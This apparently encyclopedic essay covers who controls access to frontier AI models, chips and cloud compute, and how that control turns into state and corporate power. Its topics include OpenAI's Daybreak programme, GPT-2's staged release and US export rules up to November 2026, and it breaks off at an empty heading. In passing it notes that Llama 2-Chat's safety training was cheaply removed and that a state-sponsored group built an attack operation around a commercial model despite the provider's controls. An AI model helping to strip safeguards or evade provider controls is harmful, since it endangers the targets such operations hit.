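# Access Controls on Frontier AI as Instruments of State and Corporate Power

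## What access control over frontier AI means and where it can be applied

Access control over frontier AI means deciding who may use, hold or study the most capable AI models, the computing power behind them or the research that produced them, and having the means to enforce that decision. How well it can be enforced depends on what the user already has. When a company's software uses a model over the internet that runs on the developer's machines, the developer can cut off access within minutes by disabling the company's account. But someone who has downloaded a model's files can keep running them on their own machines even if the developer takes down the download page, changes the licence or goes bankrupt.

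*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor and rate-limit use, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer loses all of these powers over downloaded copies.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as models improve. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative's definition, quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*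 (Foster, 2025), requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the whole system, and many firms that advertise openness offer only part of that. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models.

An export control is a law requiring a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. American law defines "export" broadly. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers both sending an item out of the country in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Such a release is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, warns that a demonstration, a spoken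 briefing or a site visit can count as a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

### Six places to refuse

Building a frontier model takes chips, research and people. Using one takes either the weights and hardware to run them, or a connection to someone who has both. Whoever controls any of these can deny it to others. Whether they can withdraw access after granting it depends mostly on whether they provide a continuing service or have handed over something the recipient keeps.

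Access to frontier AI is easiest to control through chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for this. Large clusters draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, sellers can withhold a physical object far more easily than an algorithm, officials can measure processing power, and a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication needs. Control therefore lies with those firms and with the governments that license their exports, above all the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The American rules assume that somebody can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls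 themselves provide none of these abilities. Without a way to control chips after a sale, a seller can only refuse further sales. Engineers have proposed chips that run only under a licence in their firmware, and chips with a remote "kill switch", though *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a full shutdown would also stop every other job on the system.

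A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out in its own data centers, so it can stop a customer's computing by closing the account. It can't as easily recover what the customer has already produced. A customer who trained a model on the rented chips and copied out the weights still has the model.

A developer can control access to a model's weights only while it keeps every copy. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) stress in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that weights can spread worldwide after a public release, with no way to retract them. Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute. Governments have tried to restrict weights before they are copied. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity* that the Biden administration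 placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time in January 2025, and that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. Such a rule can stop a developer from sending weights abroad, but it doesn't affect copies that are already there.

Access through an interface is the easiest kind to revoke, because the provider can stop answering requests. A government with authority over the provider can order it to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that an administrative order can withdraw such a model at any time, without notice and usually without contractual remedy, as customers found in June 2026 when a US order led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Interfaces also differ in how much of the model they expose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability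 Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) grades the access of outside evaluators from black-box, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, through grey-box to white-box, where the tester can examine the model's internals. After a cut-off, users keep the answers they already received, and a rival can train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation.

A developer decides whether to publish its research, and a state can require a licence before the developer shares unpublished methods with foreigners, but neither can take back a paper that people have already read. Woodward and Rogoyski cite strong encryption as a precedent. The United States classified it as a munition and tried to keep it from foreign buyers in the 1990s. The knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software, industry opposed the restrictions, and by 2000 the government had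 dismantled most of them.

People carry knowledge that nobody wrote down. Employers control them through contracts, and states do so through visas and the deemed-export rules. These controls can deny researchers access to new information but can't remove what they already know. Hosting the leading companies also doesn't guarantee that a state will retain talent. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on Stanford's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% decline in 2025 alone.

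### The five working parts

Wherever it sits, an access control needs five parts to work:

- a point of passage, which everyone who wants the thing must go through;
- a rule of eligibility;
- a check that applicants are who they say they are;
- monitoring of what they do once inside;
- a way to withdraw access.

OpenAI runs a programme that has all five. It restricts some of what its models can do in cybersecurity, because a request to find flaws in a piece of code may come from someone repairing it or from an attacker. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced an "identity and trust-based framework" for giving defenders more access to these capabilities. In April, OpenAI moved towards restricting its models less and doing more to verify who gets the sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).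 By August the programme was called Daybreak and had a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level that requires separate approval.

OpenAI restricts access at its own servers. According to its troubleshooting guide, an API request succeeds only if it comes from an approved organisation and from a project in which an administrator has enabled first Daybreak and then the particular model. These settings don't appear for organisations that OpenAI hasn't approved.

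Applicants must be doing security work on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. According to OpenAI's overview of the programme, they may not resell the access or build it into products for customers, and a purchase contract doesn't guarantee admission. Some of the criteria give OpenAI considerable discretion, such as the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

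Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check for individuals involves a government ID and know-your-customer screening. From September 1, 2026, members also had to log in with a physical security key or return to ordinary access. This requirement addresses the risk, present in every identity check, that a verified person will lend out a password. For companies, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes possible checks against business registers and tax records, along with compliance or risk screening.

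Monitoring continues after approval. Automated classifiers check for suspicious activity, and the system may block a request, slow it down or pass it to a different model.

After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. The company apologised, called the error its own, and invited those users to reapply under the current requirements, without promising to readmit them. Under the guide, applicants who fail the check cannot retry or appeal, and support staff cannot override the result. OpenAI can therefore revoke access it has already granted, and users can lose it suddenly through no fault of their own.

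The weak points of other controls are easier to see when some of these parts are missing. An export rule on chips has a point of passage, an eligibility rule and, if the exporter is careful, an identity check, but it has no monitoring or withdrawal after delivery. The same is true when a developer lets only approved applicants download model weights. Having the parts on paper also doesn't prove that they work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's list of API keys, customer screening and caps on requests, but gives the developer's framework a score of zero for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient.

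### From staged release to structured access

Developers tried a cruder arrangement before adopting these. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and said the company would not release the trained model for fear of malicious uses. OpenAI instead published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the decision a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

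*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the gaps between releases gave time to analyse risks and benefits. Four research institutions studied the full model before its release under a legal agreement. One showed that extremists could tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small final increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI had also found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

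That finding can't settle whether the delay prevented any harm, since it is equally consistent with there having been little harm to prevent. The episode does show how little OpenAI controlled. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI could choose when to release its own weights, but it couldn't reverse a release. Even so, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the tiered releases of 2026, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing for selected defenders, as a consolidation of what began with GPT-2.

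*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts generative AI systems into six levels according to how their developers first released them.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing to take back |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over time | GPT-2 | Not the versions already published |
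| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM | No |

The staged level doesn't fit well with the others, because it describes a timetable rather than what people receive. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion, another of Solaiman's staged cases, was supposed to go from hosted to downloadable, but its weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

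*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) addresses a larger gap, which is that many people who can download a model's weights cannot afford to run them. It estimates that the graphics chips needed for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, before servers and electricity. Newer models can be much larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At eight bits each, they would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $640,000 at the price given in *Beyond Release*. Renting chips costs less at first, but it leaves the user dependent on their owner. Whoever controls chips therefore keeps some control over the use of open weights, although not over any particular copy.

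The idea behind programmes like Daybreak is called structured access. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observed that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can therefore let people use a model without giving them a copy. This requires controls on who uses the model, for what and how often. It also requires controls on modification and reproduction, since a user who can retrain or rebuild the model can remove the controls on use. Both kinds of control are far easier to apply when the developer hosts the model.

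Shevlane classed the withholding of GPT-2's larger versions as "selective disclosure", not structured access. It was imprecise because the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at fake news. Microsoft had a similar problem with its chatbot DialoGPT. Its researchers were worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could either generate nothing or find substitute code online and use the model without restriction. Shevlane argued that no amount of "how to" information enables a person to do only good.

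Shevlane himself raised the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that control it. He replied that giving everyone a copy of the model doesn't distribute that power, because users gain freedom to do as they like but no say over what anyone else does. He also argued that the powerful often gain most from a freely available tool. Employees, for example, can't simply use workplace surveillance software on their boss. Both replies are reasons to doubt that open release would solve the problem, but neither answers the original objection. To address it, Shevlane relied on governments or independent bodies to set standards for who gets which capabilities. Toh and Jain were still proposing such a regime in September 2026, with regulators in charge of the tiers. Where no outside body sets the terms, the company that hosts the model also writes the eligibility rule and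 decides whether to hear complaints about it.

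## How control over knowledge becomes power

A company that controls access to a model can change how others behave without threatening anyone. To stay in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, a security firm must buy physical login keys and keep the model out of the products it sells. The British political economist Susan Strange built a theory around this kind of power. In *States and Markets* (1988), she complained that scholars of the world economy studied whatever governments were negotiating about and seldom asked whose power the rules reflected or who benefited from them.

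### Relational and structural power

In the book's second chapter, *Power in The World Economy*, she describes relational power as the familiar kind, in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. Germany had this power over neutral Sweden in 1940, when it made Sweden let German troops through. Structural power is the power to shape the arrangements within which other states, their companies and their scientists have to operate. The United States, for example, shaped the grain trade so that buyers and sellers could hedge with futures contracts, and even the Soviet Union accepted this when it bought grain.

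People under structural power still choose for themselves, but someone else has changed the consequences of their options. In the 1950s and 1960s, oil-producing states could have turned the big oil companies away, but few seriously considered it because the companies paid royalties far larger than any other income these states could hope for. The states could mount a partial challenge only after they had learned the oil business and used the royalties to build up their finances.

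Relational power can also create structural power. In both world wars, Allied warships stopped neutral merchant ships and seized those without a "navicert", a document showing that British or American authorities had approved the voyage and cargo. Traders adapted, and for a while the permits became an ordinary part of shipping. Strange points out that the Allies ended the system because they no longer needed it, not because their navies had weakened. An export licence for chips works much the same way, except that the exporter applies for it at home and no warship enforces it.

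She traces structural power to four structures. In the security structure, power belongs to whoever can protect people from violence or expose them to it. In production, it belongs to those who decide what gets made, by whom and how. In finance, it belongs to those who control credit. In the knowledge structure, it belongs to those who have knowledge others want and can set the terms of access to it. She pictures the four as the faces of a pyramid, each holding up the other three, with none always dominant. American influence over the countries that received Marshall Aid drew on all four: military strength, food and machinery, dollar credits, and a widespread belief that the United States meant well.

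### The power to exclude

Power over security, production or finance comes mainly from being able to provide something. Power over knowledge, Strange writes, often lies as much in "the negative capacity to deny knowledge, to exclude others" as in the ability to provide it. This is because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up, so it becomes scarce only if somebody restricts it. The holders may have good reason to restrict it, because sharing can reduce its value to them. A trader with inside information about a company profits from it only while the rest of the market doesn't have it.

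Her main historical example is the medieval Church. Christians believed that the Church knew how to save their souls, which gave the clergy authority over kings, whom they could excommunicate. The Church kept its sacred books in Latin, which few people could read, and persecuted rival sources of spiritual authority. Its monopoly weakened when Protestants began to believe that individuals could reach God without a priest, which made the Church's knowledge less valuable.

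Power of this kind therefore depends partly on outsiders believing that the knowledge matters and that the holder has it. They can't easily check either when an AI model is restricted. RUSI notes that some observers saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release as a publicity stunt. It also warns that early access could become a mark of exclusivity, even though tests before release reveal little about what a model will add to a real operation. A developer may gain authority by withholding a model, regardless of what the model can do.

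Strange treats both companies and states as holders of structural power because she doesn't think anyone can cleanly separate economic power from political power. Governments need money and production to act, and companies need the law and physical security that only political authority supplies. Large corporations also have chains of command, in which a middle manager obeys the managing director much as a private soldier obeys a general. Another of her reasons is that control over knowledge may lie partly beyond the reach of any state. Companies still aren't sovereign, because on her argument a developer's hold over its model rests on property law, contracts and courts, and the government that upholds these can also overrule the developer.

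### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

Strange's theory explains why excluding people brings power, but it is less helpful in explaining who will be able to exclude them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman addressed this in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that globalisation, which many people had expected to spread power more widely, had instead concentrated traffic because networks tend to grow unevenly. A bank choosing a messaging system gains most from the one that other banks already use, so the largest system attracts the most newcomers and becomes a hub.

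A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could see every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal authority over the hub's operator, even if the hub is on its territory. It also needs domestic institutions that can use that authority, including laws that compel the operator to hand over records or refuse service, officials who can interpret the records, and no strong legal or political norm against using the hub this way. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

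Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and searched them for terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, as a European Union regulation required, while the US Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT itself. In 2018, it suspended some Iranian banks again under American pressure, although the EU opposed the American sanctions. The internet, their other case, shows why domestic institutions matter. American agencies could watch a great deal of traffic through American companies, but the United States had much weaker legal and political means of cutting foreigners off.

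Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, calls compute almost a textbook case of both effects. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and three American companies hold well over 60% of the cloud market. The description fits cloud computing, where the provider keeps the chips, better than it fits chips already delivered to a buyer. Because TSMC and ASML are outside the United States, Washington cannot control the whole supply without other governments' cooperation or a way to pressure them.

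Models that run on the developer's machines come closer to Farrell and Newman's description, because every request goes through the provider. The United States has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export-control law to two of Anthropic's models, which showed that it also had a usable legal tool. A provider can in principle learn more about its customers than SWIFT learns about banks, because people paste source code, contracts and unfinished plans into their requests. But customers divide their work among competing providers, so no single company sees all of it.

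### Who gains when officials have discretion

In the SWIFT case, the state pressured an operator that had little to gain from cutting off its own members, but the operators of AI hubs may benefit from the arrangement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the second Trump administration has increasingly organised government around control of such hubs, which it uses to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The essay's example is Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their strongest models before "trusted partners" receive them.

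According to the essay, the White House gains influence over an industry without asking Congress for a new law, and with less exposure to the courts. The leading developers gain the government's endorsement and get to help write rules that smaller competitors will have to follow. Strange advised her readers to look for such bargains, often tacit, between authority and the market. Her example was the medieval prince who licensed a trade fair in return for tax.

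The evidence that developers want this bargain is suggestive at best. Just Security notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefly endorsed the order, that the company published its own policy proposals on the same day, and that one of its executives spoke of pressing for mandatory evaluations. A company trying to keep out competitors might do all this, but so might one that thought its models needed outside testing. The essay also concedes that the order may come to nothing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department moved against Anthropic, one of the leading developers that should benefit, according to the essay. This fits the claim that the administration uses hubs to punish enemies, but it fits less well with the idea that the leading companies gain as a group.

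RUSI describes the same events as securitisation, a term from security studies. It means that people in authority recast an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures and to let a small circle decide without the debate, disclosure and oversight of ordinary politics. RUSI's evidence includes changes in vocabulary. Officials and developers call models "capabilities", and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. More substantially, the executive order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government will examine. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in a published law, which shows that a government can take the dangers seriously without keeping its criteria secret.

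The concept can't settle whether the danger is real. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects to a few people deciding who gets access on terms that others can't see. If the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a restriction is well-founded or just convenient for the people imposing it.

The two accounts also emphasise different risks. Just Security warns that favoured companies will shape government policy to suit themselves. RUSI is more concerned that the government will shape what companies offer, because without a common standard each developer has to negotiate alone. Both could happen at once, with different companies. A developer on good terms with the White House may help write the rules, while one that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk would find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

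### How well the theories fit frontier models

If Strange is right, control over frontier models should affect what other countries do even before anyone cuts them off. There are signs of this. RUSI mentions a European Commission package to reduce technological dependence and a group of British companies that plans to build a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Projects of this size take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the June order against Anthropic can't have caused them, though it gave their supporters a good argument. Governments appear to have already been planning for possible exclusion.

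Farrell and Newman's theory implies that a state should have power over hosted models but almost none over weights that people have already downloaded, which matches events so far. The Chokepoint State essay implies that officials will keep their discretion over which partners to choose, and the securitisation argument implies that they will keep the criteria secret. Both arguments would look much weaker if the US government published its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal.

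Strange's theory is harder to test because she defined its main terms loosely. In *Strangely inspired*, Haggart and Germain (2025) want to revive her approach, yet they call the knowledge structure the least articulated of the four and observe that she never defines a "structure". They also take up the political scientist Carla Norrlöf's complaint that Strange does not convincingly explain how the structures affect one another. Christopher May raised a more basic problem in 1996. The knowledge structure includes the power to decide which beliefs count as true, presumably including beliefs about whether security matters more than wealth. Power over such beliefs would seem to rank above power in the other three structures, although Strange puts all four on the same level.

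This causes problems when analysts apply the theory to AI. Ereli proposes compute as a fifth structure, on which the other four increasingly depend. But Strange already counted technology as knowledge, and making chips clearly belongs to production. Her definitions don't settle whether compute needs its own structure. Analysts can add a structure whenever a new resource becomes important, which makes it hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

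Haggart and Germain try to make the framework more precise by asking who regulates knowledge and who legitimates it. For a frontier model, regulation would cover who may use it and on what terms, while legitimation would cover whose judgement of its abilities and dangers people accept. A developer often controls both, because it chooses which outsiders may test its claims. RUSI reports that evaluators, developers and regulators still have no shared understanding of what "adequate" access for such tests would be. Controls on users and evaluators therefore deserve separate attention, even if the same company applies both.

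Farrell and Newman's theory is limited in a different way, because they developed it for networks. SWIFT is valuable to a bank because other banks use it. An Iranian bank cut off from SWIFT in 2012 couldn't have solved its problem by writing better messaging software, since the banks it wanted to pay would still have been on SWIFT. Someone who loses access to an AI model needs only another model that can do the job, and it matters little which one others use. A competitor can therefore win customers one at a time, whereas a rival to SWIFT has to persuade many banks to move together. Changing models takes some work, because companies build software and habits around a particular one, but they can switch without waiting for others.

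Models are also easier to reproduce than a payment network. Weights can leak, and competitors can distill a model or reach the same abilities independently, as happened with GPT-2. RUSI judged in June 2026 that open-weight models had sharply narrowed the gap with closed ones, and that some were approaching the frontier on cybersecurity tests. In its view, closed models were still better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit software flaws.

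The user's skill matters too. RUSI cites a case from late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group built its own software around a commercially available model. It didn't need privileged access to an unreleased system, and the provider's controls didn't keep it out.

Withholding a model therefore mostly delays other people, and the power it gives depends on how much the delay hurts them. A few weeks' delay could badly hurt a bank trying to repair its software if attackers already had the stronger model, while a translation agency might hardly notice the same delay.

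### When control of access gives power

These arguments suggest that controlling access gives power when there are few suppliers, the substitutes are poor, and the controller can both enforce the exclusion and tolerate the resulting harm to itself. If any one of these conditions fails badly, the others don't help much.

A customer's protection against being cut off depends on how many suppliers can act independently. Three competing American developers give a foreign customer some protection against any one of them, but little against a US government order that covers all three. Washington can therefore have power over foreign users that no single American company has. Its position is weaker where an essential supplier is in another country, as ASML is in the Netherlands.

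Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the task and on how soon the user needs it. An older open-weight model may be adequate for summarising documents but useless for finding a subtle flaw in an operating system. Substitutes also improve as excluded users learn, which is how the oil-producing states eventually gained some leverage over the oil companies.

Enforcing an access rule requires a way to distinguish the people it excludes from everyone else. The June directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying, according to RUSI. A control that can't distinguish between users may keep people out very effectively, but it does more harm with every customer it wasn't meant to affect.

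When a government orders a cut-off, the developer loses revenue, and the whole national industry may lose the trust of foreign customers. Companies have tried to limit that damage in advance. RUSI recounts that Microsoft promised Europeans it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services there. A developer that depends on its customers' fees can't credibly threaten to drop many of them at once, but a government that loses none of those fees may be more willing to carry out the threat. Every cut-off also gives customers a reason to pay for alternatives, so a state or company that often cuts off access is likely to face better substitutes the next time.

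## Chips and rented computing power

Chips are the easiest part of frontier AI to keep from a rival. Besides TSMC and ASML, there are several other companies that a buyer can't easily avoid. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips sold outside China. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

Most of these chips are made in Asia, so a law limited to goods leaving the United States would not cover a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule fills this gap. It applies American export law to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC depends on American machines and software, so it may need a US licence to ship a chip that has never been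 in the United States.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how the United States applied the rule to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. It put them on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Any foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) then needed a US licence to supply them.

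Foreign companies have a strong reason to comply, since a foundry that ignored the rule could lose its American supplies. Washington has less leverage over foreign governments. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), a Senate proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. The proposal suggests that existing rules don't cover everything those allies sell.

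### How the rules measure a chip

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had much the same processor as its leading H100 but slower links, and sold it legally in China until the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test. The new rule dropped link speed and made total processing performance, or TPP, the main measure.

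The formula is TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip processes. Multiplying by it makes results at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on eight-bit numbers as on sixteen-bit ones. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value is used.

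Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so its TPP is the same.

The 2023 revision also extended the controls to buyers outside China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), the revision introduced the requirement for a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

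### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to manage the worldwide supply of AI chips. The basic change was a licence requirement for advanced chips going to any country, including foreign-made chips that fell under the foreign direct product rule (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). How easily a buyer could get chips depended on which of three tiers its country was in.

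The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Buyers there could avoid the licence requirement on certain conditions. Hogan Lovells notes that for some transactions the recipient had to promise not to transfer computing power outside the group, even by renting it out. If a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the government had to receive that promise before the chips left.

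Most other countries, including India and Poland, were in the middle tier. Each had a default allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company could apply to become an approved data-centre operator, and if approved, its chips would not count against the host country's allocation. Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). China and the other countries under an American arms embargo made up the bottom tier, for which the American government would normally refuse a licence.

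This would have been structural power in Strange's sense, because a middle-tier government would have had to plan its national AI projects around a number Washington had chosen.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added the control on closed models' weights, under a new classification, 4E091. It applied only to the very largest models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

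Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how this left companies unsure whether older requirements restated in the rule still applied. On Sunday, May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still applied. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) call the weekend release rare.

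### Renting what you can't buy

All these rules concerned the delivery of chips. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a server outside China, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

The gap came from the Commerce Department's reading of the law. The department concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia that rented chips to a company in Beijing sent no hardware, software or controlled technology to China, so on this reading it needed no licence.

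According to TechSpot, Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, built its business on running billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia and renting the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China, which would have been illegal under the older rules. Better inspections might catch diversion, but stopping the renting, which is legal, would require a change in the rules.

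The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that ABC News reported. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. New restrictions on renting computing power came only in November 2026, a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

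### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre serving companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The rule doesn't declare renting to be an export. The licence requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and officials review applications case by case.

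A data centre needs a licence only if it provides these customers with more than 12 million TPP. Each H100 or H200 has about 15,800 TPP, so 758 of them just exceed the threshold. They would cost about $24 million at the price per chip used in *Beyond Release*.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The cluster had about 32 million TPP, so renting it abroad would now need a licence. A company could stay under the threshold by renting 757 of the chips and still train a model like V3. If the chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's, training would take about five months instead of two. The largest models of 2026, however, need far more computing power.

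An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a single system. A customer might still rent smaller amounts from separate, unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running a finished model, because different sites can answer different users.

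The rule also applies to changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. The rule covers American chips even inside foreign-made servers. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain a small share of American content, but this rule does not.

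Data centres that were already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Washington can't switch off chips it has already allowed to be exported, so it uses future orders as leverage. An operator that plans to expand therefore has more to lose than one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster says the government makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier rental arrangements, so some operators may dispute their past liability.

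#### Five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The bureau says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

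According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The security argument for the exemption is that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. The exemption also gives them a commercial advantage in the countries where Chinese customers have been renting computing power, although they still need a licence to serve those customers above the threshold.

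The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre chips under export control unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is based in a country subject to a licence requirement. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including classification 4E091, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, without which it would have little control over shipments between foreign countries.

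#### Who has to check

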